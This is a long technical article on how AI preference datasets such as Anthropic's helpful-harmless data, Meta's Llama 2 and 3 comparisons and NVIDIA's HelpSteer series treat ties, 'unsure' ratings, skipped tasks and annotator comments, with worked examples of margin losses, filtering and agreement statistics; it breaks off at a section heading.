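Anthropic has released both parts of the dataset. Each item contains a prompt, two replies and a label for the preferred one, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which trained models on the data. The strength ratings are missing, so outsiders can't tell a fairly weak preference from a very strong one. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly complain that the harmless part has no labels for how serious a harm is and gives a silly prompt about alphabet soup the same weight as one about violent crime.

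Outsiders can't recover the removed comparisons either. The version that Wang, Zheng and colleagues released includes "preference strength," but this is an estimate from their reward models, not the annotators' own rating.

Anthropic also published a set of 38,961 red-teaming conversations. According to Ganguli and colleagues, these records include an anonymous number for each annotator and a rating from 0 to 4 of how successful the whole attack was, but not how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen reply at each turn. Matching these conversations with the comparison data might reveal a turn whose comparison is missing. Anthropic could have removed it as a weakest preference, or it could be missing for another reason, such as the filter for personal information. Even if it was a weakest preference, the conversation would contain only the reply the annotator picked, so no one could judge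 whether the two replies had been equally good, equally bad or slightly different.

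## What did Llama 2 do with "negligibly better / unsure"?

Meta, like Anthropic, made its annotators pick a winner even when they saw no real difference between two responses, but it trained on those pairs instead of dropping them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a training loss with a margin that grew with preference strength. The margin was zero for the weakest rating, so the reward model learned from each of those pairs as an ordinary win.

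### First a winner, then a rating

An annotator wrote a message to the model, read two responses and picked one. To make the responses differ, Meta generated them with two versions of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The annotator then rated the chosen response "significantly better," "better," "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure."

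Annotators therefore had to pick a winner before they could say they were unsure. Suppose someone asks for a toast for their grandmother's birthday and gets one funny toast and one touching one. An annotator who finds them equally good might pick the funny toast and rate it "negligibly better / unsure," and so might an annotator who finds the funny toast very slightly better.

The label also covers pairs where the annotator can't tell which response is better. If two responses give different deadlines for filing a tax return and the annotator doesn't know the right one, the pair gets the same rating as the toasts, even though one response may be far better.

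Touvron and colleagues say they chose binary comparisons mainly to get the most diverse prompts, and that other schemes are worth considering. They don't elaborate, but presumably an annotator who judges only two responses has more time to write new prompts. That is a reason to show two responses instead of the nine that OpenAI sometimes showed, but not to leave out a tie button, since including one would not have reduced the number of prompts Meta collected.

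Meta did allow ties when it compared its finished models with competitors' models, using a seven-point scale with "About the same" in the middle. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%. Three annotators rated each pair, so some of these ties may come from how Meta combined their votes. Even so, the result suggests that people often have no clear preference between two good models. When producing training data, annotators had to pick a winner even if they had no clear preference.

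Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. In the helpfulness task, they judged how well a response fulfilled the request. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior and picked the safest response. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but would break the safety guidelines, so a single question about quality would have made annotators weigh helpfulness against safety. Meta also trained a separate reward model for each. Like OpenAI's ranking of criteria, separating the guidelines prevents some non-choices by narrowing the question. It doesn't help annotators choose between the two toasts, which are helpful in different ways.

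### A zero margin is not a zero weight

Without a margin, Meta's loss is the same as OpenAI's, −log s(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss treats all wins alike. To make the scores differ more when annotators saw a bigger difference, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from d:

L = −log s(d − m).

Suppose the chosen response scores half a point higher than the rejected one, so d = 0.5. With a margin of 0, the loss is 0.47. With a margin of 1, it is 0.97, and the chosen response would need to score 1.5 points higher to bring the loss back to 0.47.

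The gradient is

dL/dd = s(d − m) − 1,

which is always negative, so training always widens the gap between the chosen response and the rejected one. The researchers tried a small and a large set of margins. The table adds the gradient at d = 0.5 for each.

| Rating | Small margin | Gradient | Large margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | −0.62 | 3 | −0.92 |
| Better | 2/3 | −0.54 | 2 | −0.82 |
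| Slightly better | 1/3 | −0.46 | 1 | −0.62 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |

Training on an "unsure" pair therefore still raises the score of its nominal winner. Its gradient is about 60% as large as that of a "significantly better" pair with the small margins, and about 40% as large with the large ones. Treating the pair as a tie with a target of 0.5 would instead narrow the gap between the two scores, with a gradient of +0.12 here. To give "unsure" pairs no weight, Meta would have had to drop them or multiply their loss by zero. NVIDIA later compared margins with a loss that multiplies each pair's term by its preference strength.

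A margin of zero still makes sense if annotators with no preference pick at random, because random picks with no margin average out to the effect of a tie. If these annotators choose by habit instead, the reward model learns that habit.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers set margins like Meta's by hand, without any model of how people give graded ratings. The arithmetic supports their objection, because with a margin of 1 and equal scores, s(d − m) is 0.27 for each response, so the two chances of winning add up to 0.54 instead of 1. Some models of ties treat the remaining 0.46 as the chance of a tie, but Meta's annotators couldn't record one.

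Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn a set of thresholds from the data. The thresholds divide the possible values of d into bands, one for each rating, with a middle band for pairs that the annotator finds about equal or is unsure about. If the middle band runs from −0.5 to 0.5, an "unsure" answer pulls d toward zero, whether d is positive or negative. The bands on either side of the middle one are for "negligibly better". Meta's combined label would fall partly in the middle band and partly in these two, so anyone using this method on Meta's data would first have to decide where to put it.

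### What the margin changed

Touvron and colleagues tested both sets of margins on the helpfulness data. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher.

| Rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
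| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large margin helped most on "significantly better" pairs, where accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Neither set of margins raised overall accuracy by more than half a point. The researchers argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the model, which would make the gain more valuable than the average suggests.

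Accuracy on the weakest rating stayed at 54–55% throughout. It should have been close to 50% if annotators had picked at random, so their picks seem to contain a little information. For example, accuracy would be 54.5% if a quarter of the picks were slight but real preferences that the model predicted 68% of the time and the rest were random. But a weak habit shared by many annotators, such as favoring longer responses, could produce the same result, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from accuracy alone.

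As a side effect, the margins pushed the reward model's scores toward two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change and recommend more work on calibration. The split could be especially harmful for close pairs. If two toasts of nearly equal quality end up at opposite extremes, reinforcement learning will strongly favor one even though annotators saw almost no difference.

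In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used Meta's scale, including the combined bottom label, but had GPT-4 assign the ratings to part of Anthropic's data. Training with margins raised accuracy on Anthropic's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. Qin and colleagues treat reward model score differences that cluster around zero as a lack of confidence, and a wider spread as an improvement. They are right about pairs with a clear winner, but a difference near zero is the correct prediction for two equally good responses.

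### Why "unsure" became more common

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches and kept updating the models that wrote the responses. Over time, "negligibly better / unsure" ratings became much more common and "significantly better" ratings became rarer. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good responses.

This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the task also got harder. Annotators moved from fairly simple prompts to more complex ones, and the average response grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last. A long answer to a difficult question takes more effort to check, so some annotators may have been unsure because they couldn't judge the responses, not because the responses were equally good. Both cases get the same label, so the ratings can't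 show how much each contributed.

New annotators also joined as the project grew, but they are a less likely cause because Meta tested candidates before hiring them. In one of four tests, candidates graded and ranked answers, and their preferences had to match those of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how common weak ratings were. Without a margin, the reward model was right on 62.5% of all helpfulness test pairs, but on at least 66.9% of those with one of the two strongest ratings. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs was therefore lower than average, but no lower than the 54.5% it reached on "unsure" pairs. If the average counts every pair equally, at least about 35% of the pairs must have had one of the two weakest ratings. The same calculation with the final safety reward model gives a minimum of more than half of the safety test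 pairs.

The training data probably contained an even larger share of weak ratings. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so every batch counted equally in the test results. But the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last three made up 45% of the total.

### When Meta discarded a choice

For safety comparisons, Meta also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs, only the preferred response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

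The "both unsafe" option let annotators record that neither response was acceptable, which a forced choice normally hides. They still had to pick a winner, but Meta knew that the winner was bad too. The helpfulness task had no equivalent option. If both responses gave the wrong time in Singapore, the annotator picked one and rated how much better it was, and Meta couldn't tell from the answer that both were wrong.

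Meta used the safety label in a second loss that trained the safety reward model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. With this loss, the share of unsafe responses the model correctly flagged rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, using a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy at predicting which of two unsafe responses annotators preferred rose only from 59.5% to 59.9%.

Absolute scores mattered because Meta applied a cutoff to them during reinforcement learning. A response normally received its helpfulness score, but it received its safety score instead if that score was below 0.15 or if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers. The cutoff makes sense only if a low score means that a response is unsafe, and comparisons alone don't establish that.

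Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in two weeks. One response gives a starvation diet, and the other explains why losing weight that fast is dangerous and suggests a slower plan. An annotator might mark the diet as unsafe but pick it anyway because it answers the question.

This annotator did choose a response, and Meta removed the answer because the chosen response was the less safe one. The guidelines told annotators to pick the safest response, so some of these answers were probably mistakes, and it was reasonable to remove those. But the paper's stated reason is that the researchers believe people will also prefer safer responses. The excluded pairs are the ones that could have been evidence against that belief.

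Removing choices can also distort the data more than removing ties does. Suppose 100 annotators judge the diet pair, with 80 picking the safe response and 20 the unsafe one. The score difference that best fits all their votes is the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. Without the 20 dissenting votes, the safe response wins every time, and no finite difference minimizes the loss. Suppose instead that 60 pick the safe response, 20 pick the unsafe one and 20 call it a tie. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, the best difference is about 0.85. Dropping the ties raises it only to about 1.1, because the 20 votes for the unsafe response remain.

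Meta thus trained the safety reward model to score a safe response above an unsafe one, even when annotators preferred the unsafe one. Meta could reasonably want this from a safety model. OpenAI did something similar when it ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in its evaluation guidelines, but its annotators knew the rule before they answered. The three published percentages add up to 100, so they don't show how many choices Meta overruled.

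The exclusion also makes the safety reward model look more accurate. The model predicted the annotator's choice in about 94% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but those pairs excluded any where the annotator had chosen the unsafe one. On the other 82% of pairs, where both responses were safe or both were unsafe, its accuracy was between 56% and 60%.

### Llama 3 and after

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, annotators again picked one of two responses and rated how strongly they preferred it. They could also edit the chosen response to improve it. The four ratings were "significantly better," "better," "slightly better" and "marginally better." The scale no longer included "unsure," so an annotator with no preference had to claim a marginal one.

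For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model and ran direct preference optimization only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better." It discarded pairs with the other two ratings as "similar responses." This filter was stricter than Anthropic's, which removed only the weakest of four strengths. Applied to Llama 2's test sets, it would have removed at least about a third of the helpfulness pairs and more than half of the safety pairs. Llama 3's annotators may have used the scale differently, so the share of Llama 3 pairs removed could have been higher or lower.

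As with Anthropic's filter, the latest batches probably lost the largest share of their data. For direct preference optimization, Meta mainly used these batches because their responses came from its best models so far. Meta also made prompts more complex after each round to target the models' weaknesses. That may have produced a larger number of clear differences between responses, or just more responses that were hard to judge.

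Meta also dropped the margin, explaining that the improvements diminished as the data grew. The filter would have made the margin less useful anyway, because the small margins for the two strongest ratings, the only ones left, would have been 1 and 2/3, which hardly differ. Other developers have not settled on a method either, and Lambert writes that using preference strength in training has not become standard practice.

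*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that, "following Llama 2," Meta used all its preference data after filtering out samples with similar responses. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama 2 paper, in which Touvron and colleagues report training the helpfulness reward model on *all* of Meta's helpfulness data and mention no such filter. They also assigned a margin to "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, which would have been pointless if they had removed those pairs. Perhaps "following Llama 2" refers only to using all the available data, and the filter was new. Meta may instead have filtered some of the Llama 2 data without reporting it, but the first reading fits the published details better.

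Meta published much less about its next generation of models, Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of direct preference optimization to fix remaining problems with response quality. Meta removed more than half of its fine-tuning data because other Llama models had rated it too easy. The post doesn't explain how Meta collected preferences or treated close pairs. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which assesses Meta's disclosures about Llama 4, gives the company zero points both for describing the sources of its new human-generated data and for describing the instructions it gave the people who produced it.

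## When could HelpSteer annotators decline to pick a winner?

NVIDIA let its annotators decline to pick a winner only when both responses were very bad. If both were good, annotators had to pick one as better. NVIDIA then averaged several annotators' votes for each pair, and 22% of pairs had an average that rounded to zero, which would represent a tie. It excluded those pairs when training its reward models.

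### Scores without comparisons

The HelpSteer series began with ratings of single responses. In the first dataset, HelpSteer, one annotator scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues kept these five scales, which run from 0 to 4, in *HelpSteer2*, but had at least three annotators score each response. If the three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more annotators scored it too.

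A rating format doesn't need a tie button because an annotator can give two responses the same score. Someone who likes a funny toast and a touching one equally can give both a 4, and someone who sees two wrong times for Singapore can give both a 0. NVIDIA trained reward models to predict the scores by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and score, so two 4s pull both predictions toward 4 and two 0s pull both toward 0. The Bradley–Terry loss can't distinguish a tie between good responses from a tie between bad ones. According to figures Wang and colleagues published with HelpSteer2-Preference, about 27% of HelpSteer2's pairs had equal helpfulness scores.

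HelpSteer2's guidelines also included a three-point scale for annotators to report how confident they were in their ratings. If two responses gave different tax deadlines and an annotator didn't know which was right, they could have given both a 2 and marked low confidence. But the released labels cover only the five qualities, so they don't show which ratings annotators were unsure about.

### Seven options and no tie

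For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first scored the two responses and then compared them, choosing one of seven options.

| Code | Option |
|---|---|
| −3 | First response much better |
| −2 | First response better |
| −1 | First response slightly better |
| 1 | Second response slightly better |
| 2 | Second response better |
| 3 | Second response much better |
| −100 | Neither response is valid |

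Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder for small differences. They cite Anthropic's and Meta's formats as their inspiration, but theirs was stricter. Anthropic told annotators to press one of the small middle buttons if two replies were equally good, and Meta's weakest rating included the word "unsure." HelpSteer's weakest option was "slightly better," so annotators had to rate one reply as better even if they saw no difference.

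In that case, the written guidelines told annotators to use "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference. If the responses were otherwise tied, annotators were to choose the shorter one, and if the lengths were also equal, to use their own judgment. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, by Wang and colleagues, added more tie-breakers. Annotators could consider typos or how simple or complex the language was. The guidelines also linked preference strength to the helpfulness scores, so if two responses had the same score, annotators could prefer one only slightly.

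One example in the 2024 guidelines, about the benefits of renewable energy, resembles incomparability. According to the sample answer, the two responses "approach the prompt from slightly different angles," and one "could consider" the first better because it adds information about the transition to renewables. Despite this hedging, the example illustrates the rating "better," not "slightly better." An annotator who learned from it might record a fairly strong preference between two responses that were good in different ways.

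NVIDIA gave similar instructions to some of its HelpSteer3 reward models, which write an analysis before they score two responses. The prompt offers six rankings, none of which is a tie or "neither," and requires the models to differentiate the responses strictly even if they gave both the same helpfulness score.

### When "neither" was allowed

Under the 2024 guidelines, annotators chose "Neither response is valid" if neither response followed the instructions or gave a correct answer. The option was only for "egregious issues." If both responses did what the user asked and had no critical error, annotators had to pick a winner, even if both could be much better. HelpSteer3's guidelines repeat this rule and allow the option only if both responses score 1 or 2 for helpfulness on a new 1-to-5 scale.

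HelpSteer's option to decline covers only one of the five kinds of non-choice, though Meta's helpfulness annotators had no such option. HelpSteer annotators had no suitable option when they found two good responses equal, could not compare them, or could not tell which of two plausible answers was true.

Even for bad responses, the "neither" option combines two judgments, that both responses are too bad to use and that they are equally bad. A pair scored 1 and 2 qualifies for "neither," although the annotator has just rated one response higher. HelpSteer3's guidelines then required the annotator to write a reason beginning with the statement that one response "is as unhelpful as" the other.

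NVIDIA's two papers describe different treatments of the −100 votes. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues excluded the votes themselves, which left some tasks with fewer than three usable votes. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues say they followed the earlier dataset in removing every sample with at least one such vote.

The difference matters when annotators disagree about whether a pair is usable. Suppose two annotators say that neither time for Singapore is valid, and a third calls 8 pm slightly better than 10 pm. The 2025 rule discards the pair. Under the 2024 rule as described, the third vote could become the label, even though most of the annotators saw no point in naming a winner. The 2025 rule avoids this mistake, but it also lets one annotator remove a pair on which four others see a clear winner. It probably removes more pairs from hard prompts, because models are more likely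 to fail them badly.

The 2024 paper reports that "neither" votes and skipped tasks left fewer than 10% of samples with under three usable votes. It doesn't count the "neither" votes separately.

### How averaging brought ties back

Three to five annotators judged each task. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes that were closest together and rounded their mean to the nearest whole number. They removed a task if the highest and lowest of those three votes were more than two points apart. The table shows the result for several sets of votes. The second and fourth are the paper's own examples.

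| All votes | Three closest | Spread | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.33 | Response 2 slightly better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | Zero, left out of training |
| −1, 1, 2 | −1, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.67 | Removed for spread |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1.33 | Removed for spread |
| −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | −1 | Response 1 slightly better |

The spread rule removed 10% of tasks and left 9,125. Of these, 2,007 (22%) averaged to zero. Wang and colleagues dropped these too, leaving 7,118 pairs, because they considered a near-zero average a sign of low confidence that might add noise to training.

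A final score of zero always comes from a two-to-one split in which all three annotators chose "slightly better." No annotator could enter a zero, and votes for opposite winners pass the spread rule only if they are −1 and 1. Once the zeros are removed, all the votes that NVIDIA kept for each of the remaining 7,118 pairs favor the same response.

Removing ties discards much more than the phrase suggests, because a two-to-one split is rounded to a tie and then dropped from the training data. Such a split is some evidence for the majority's choice. Counting each vote separately in the Bradley–Terry loss would give a target of 1/3 or 2/3, and the best-fitting score difference would be about 0.7 points in the majority's favor.

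The procedure is also an unreliable way to find real ties, and adding annotators makes it worse when it should help. Suppose annotators see no difference between two responses, and each picks a slight winner by tossing a coin. Three annotators split two to one 75% of the time, so NVIDIA would drop three quarters of these pairs and treat the rest as unanimous preferences. With four annotators, only an even split produces a zero, which happens 37.5% of the time. With five, at least three must agree, and NVIDIA keeps those three votes, so the pair can never average to zero.

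The tie-breaking rule adds to the problem, because three annotators who see a tie and follow the guidelines will all vote for the shorter response. Since their votes agree, the pair enters training as a slight preference for brevity. NVIDIA would be more likely to discard the tie if the annotators ignored the rule and guessed. But the rule didn't bias the models toward short responses overall. In HelpSteer3, a reward model trained on the English data scored a short correct response above a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was longer.

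### How much of the agreement is selection?

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D₀.

Here D is the average squared difference between two annotators' votes on the same task, and D₀ is the average they would get by chance, given how often they use each option. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a four-point gap on the 0–4 scale counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

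| Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All preference votes | 0.489 |
| Three closest votes, wide spreads removed | 0.843 |
| Zeros also removed | 0.878 |

The rise in agreement from the first row to the last comes entirely from selection. NVIDIA removed votes and tasks because of disagreement, then measured agreement among those that were left. No annotator voted again or received better instructions in between.

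The later figures reveal little, because filtering raises kappa even when votes are random. If three annotators chose among the six preferences at random, kappa would start at 0. Of the 216 possible combinations of votes, 60 have a spread of two or less, and kappa among those 60 is 0.83 on the −3 to 3 scale. Six of the 60 have averages that round to zero, and removing them raises kappa to 0.86. After filtering, random votes would therefore look almost as reliable as NVIDIA's real ones.

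NVIDIA's annotators agreed much more than chance would predict. Their raw kappa was 0.489, so the average squared difference between their ratings was about half of what chance would give. The spread rule would have removed 72% of the random tasks but removed only 10% of the real ones. Part of that gap comes from the extra annotators. A task with five usable votes can never fail the rule, because at least three votes must fall on the same side, and votes on the same side are at most two points apart.

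Selection explains only part of the improvement in agreement on the HelpSteer2 ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 while NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines for unusual cases and reviewed each annotation at least twice. But they also kept only the three closest ratings and removed the work of some annotators who often disagreed with others. Filtering out ratings that were still widely spread then raised agreement to 0.791. In all, Wang and colleagues excluded about half of the annotations. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had found that agreement was a poor guide to the quality of an annotator's conversations.

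Whether this selection improves the data depends on why annotators disagree. Removing an outlying vote makes sense if the annotator misread the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, investigated this using individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. They assumed that each annotator preferred the response they scored higher for helpfulness. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. In 15% of all pairs, each response was clearly preferred by at least one annotator.

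The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In HelpSteer2, length played a part in 44% of cases, formatting in 32%, errors in the responses in 24%, and unclear prompts and aesthetic taste in 22% each. When someone asks for a description of two styles of hot pot, for example, one annotator may prefer a list for each city and another a list for each difference, and neither is mistaken. Sorting disagreements also takes judgment, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.58), so the percentages are rough. Still, it would be hard to conclude from these results that most outlying votes are errors.

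The best evidence for filtering is that it improved results on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. NVIDIA's model scored 93.7 with the filters, 92.7 when Wang and colleagues put back the tasks with widely spread votes, and 92.3 when they also used all the votes instead of the closest three. But every RewardBench pair has a designated winner, so a model can't score higher by recognizing that two responses are about equally good. Wang and colleagues also didn't restore the zeros in these experiments.

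Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2 preferences, combining each pair's votes into one label. When annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 75% chance of winning. When most annotators had rated the responses equal, that average was still 67%. Some of the excess over 50% could be noise, because the higher-scored response's chance can't fall below 50%. Even so, the model separated ties from clear preferences only weakly.

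### What changed in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as its predecessor. About 46% are general tasks, 12% concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 22% are coding tasks and 20% are in languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, STEM and coding tasks, and a company called Translated supplied them for the multilingual tasks.

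HelpSteer3 used the same seven options and the same averaging as HelpSteer2-Preference, but its scores were distributed differently. In HelpSteer2-Preference, scores clustered around zero, with 22% of pairs at zero and another 33% showing only a slight preference. In HelpSteer3, the general, STEM and coding scores had two peaks, near −2 and 2. Only the multilingual scores still peaked near zero.

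The paper offers two possible explanations, and neither fits all the data. The first is that Scale AI trained its annotators to give stronger judgments than Translated did. But Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where scores peaked at zero, so its training would have had to change between the two datasets. The second is that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied prompts for HelpSteer2. But the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their scores have two peaks. If the training did change, the share of near-ties in a dataset may depend as much on how a vendor trains its annotators as on the responses.

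The distribution of votes also affects kappa, which compares disagreement with the overall spread of votes. Kappa was 0.896 on general tasks and 0.857 on multilingual ones, where votes stayed closer to zero. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the average squared difference between two annotators at about 0.9 in both groups, so the multilingual annotators seem to have disagreed about as much as the others.

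Kappa was 0.890 for HelpSteer3 as a whole. The paper compares this with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but that figure excludes the zeros, while the sample count beside it, 9,125, includes them. HelpSteer3's figure includes its zeros, so the fairer comparison is with 0.843, the HelpSteer2-Preference kappa with zeros included.

### What a zero means in the public data

NVIDIA's public HelpSteer3 data includes scores of zero and some of the individual votes. According to the data page, each sample has an overall score and the votes of up to three annotators, with a short reason for each vote. When four or five people judged a task, the public data leaves out the votes furthest from the others. It also contains no "neither" votes.

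HelpSteer2-Preference seems to have kept similar information. The later paper's count of 9,125 samples includes the zeros. The 2024 paper also describes a set of 24,698 written reasons, or 2.71 per task, in which annotators state which response they preferred. Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" votes from this set too.

A zero has three meanings in NVIDIA's documents. The 2024 paper treats it as disagreement among annotators. The data page defines it as a tie, where "Response 1 is about the same as Response 2." In *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), which prepares the data for direct preference optimization, a zero means uncertainty, and the program logs a warning that "we don't know which response is better."

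The program then enters Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response. Because the two texts are identical, the model always gives them the same score. The difference d is therefore 0, the loss stays at about 0.69, and the gradient is zero, so the pair has no effect on what the model learns. This method leaves out Response 2, whereas a soft label of 0.5 would have pulled the scores of the two real responses together.

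Researchers can look at the individual votes for a particular pair instead. Every pair scored zero has at least one annotator who preferred the first response and at least one who preferred the second. None voted for a tie, because the interface had no option for one.

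## What became of skipped tasks and written reasons?

Annotators who have no tie button can still skip the task, or pick a winner and explain their doubt in a comment. Some projects also let them rewrite a poor response. Skips, comments and rewrites can all carry more information than a tie, if the company keeps them.

### Who could skip, and why

InstructGPT's ranking screen had a Skip button. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to try to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Mild ambiguity was not enough reason to skip a prompt, since the reward model's training data included prompts that annotators had marked as ambiguous.

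Wang and colleagues report a broader reason for skipping in HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators skipped tasks they "were unable to rate effectively," which could cover an unclear prompt, an unfamiliar subject or two responses they couldn't rank. Annotators scored the responses for HelpSteer2 and compared them in the same task, so a skip presumably removed both the scores and the comparison.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave annotators a list of flags, and ticking any of them ended the task. The flags covered personal data, code or languages outside the annotator's group, questions about the assistant itself, responses that would need more than 2,000 words, events after July 2024, and abilities the models lacked, such as opening a web page. Annotators also had to flag requests for copyrighted text, unsafe content, and medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The user's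 intentions made no difference, so annotators had to flag even a novelist's question about how a hero might build a bomb to escape from prison. All the flags described the task, so an annotator who understood it but could not rank the responses had no flag to tick.

Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, so they had less need to skip tasks. They didn't have to judge a C++ program, for example, unless they had asked for one. They could still get two responses that they couldn't rank.

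Suppose a user writes that his mother is tired of chemotherapy and asks whether she should stop. One response argues for continuing, and the other for comfort care. Four annotators skip the task. The first can't tell from the message how ill the mother is. The second knows nothing about cancer. The third lost a parent last year and finds the conversation distressing. The fourth understands both responses and thinks no one could defend ranking one above the other.

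If annotators have only a Skip button, the company sees four identical skips, but it should respond to each differently. It should clarify or drop the prompt for the first annotator, find a doctor to replace the second, and give the third other work. The fourth has made a judgment about the responses, which the company should record. HelpSteer3's flags wouldn't distinguish these cases either, because all four annotators would tick "medical advice."

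A company could learn more from skips with no written reason by recording who skipped what. Someone who skips every coding task probably can't code. If everyone skips the same prompt, the prompt is probably the problem, although the skips alone don't show whether it was unclear or had no defensible answer.

### How often did annotators skip?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, skips and "neither" votes together left fewer than 10% of samples with fewer than three usable votes. Wang and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two.

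The published counts of written reasons allow a rough check. If each of the 9,125 tasks had three votes with a reason for each, there would be 27,375 reasons. NVIDIA released 24,698 after removing the 7.6% that didn't state a winner. If that percentage refers to the same set of votes, there were about 26,700 before the removal, about 650 fewer than 27,375. About 7% of tasks would then lack one vote, which fits the reported figure.

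This is a low estimate of how often annotators skipped or voted "neither." A task with five annotators could lose two votes and still have three, and a task that everyone skipped would have no label, so it would not be among the 9,125.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate count of "neither" votes from a small test in which in-house annotators compared responses to 50 prompts, with three people judging each pair. For 6 of the 50 prompts (12%), at least one person said that both responses were invalid. "Neither" votes alone might therefore explain most of the shortfall in HelpSteer2-Preference, though 50 prompts are too few to say so with confidence.

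In HelpSteer3-Preference, each flag stood for a reason not to rate the task, so NVIDIA could have counted how often annotators ticked each one. The paper's summary statistics cover conversation length, agreement between annotators and the average preference, but not these counts.

### Reasons that had to begin with a verdict

HelpSteer2-Preference asked annotators to explain each preference in a text box, with little guidance on how to write it. Annotators wrote about four sentences on average. Wang and colleagues found that 7.6% of the explanations didn't state a winner. Some of these listed each response's strengths and weaknesses, some compared the responses only on particular qualities, and some described them as equal.

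The scale had no tie, so the annotators who called the responses equal had already recorded a preference for one of them. Their comments are direct evidence that a recorded choice can differ from what the annotator thought. NVIDIA removed all the explanations without a stated winner, about 2,000 by the estimate above, because it wanted a uniform format that software could read. It considered having a language model rewrite them, or adding a sentence that matched the recorded preference, but decided that the extra data wasn't worth the risk of errors and contradictions. Wang and colleagues don't count how many of the removed explanations described a tie.

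The rules for HelpSteer3-Preference made such comments much harder to write. Wang and colleagues asked annotators for one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words. The first sentence had to state the verdict, for example that Response 1 was slightly better than Response 2. Annotators were to avoid vague statements, lists and first-person phrases such as "I think that." Only "neither" votes opened differently, by saying that the two responses were equally unhelpful.

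In the earlier birthday toast example, an annotator might want to write, "I can't rank these. I'd read out the funny one, but my sister would choose the touching one." Under the rules, this might become "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2. Its jokes suit a party, while Response 2 is more sentimental." The second version still mentions what is good about each toast, but a reader can no longer tell that the annotator was undecided.

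A sample explanation in the 2024 guidelines already had this impersonal style. It compares two correct answers about photosynthesis and says that "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred," without saying who prefers it.

A fixed opening sentence lets software find the winner easily, and the ban on vague statements discourages empty comments. But when two responses are hard to compare, "I think" may accurately express the labeler's uncertainty.

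HelpSteer3's annotators also wrote a longer comment on each response, of two to ten sentences, to explain its helpfulness score. They could express doubt in these comments, but the guidelines prohibited mentioning the other response. Their comparison of the two responses was limited to two sentences.

### Did the reasons help a reward model?

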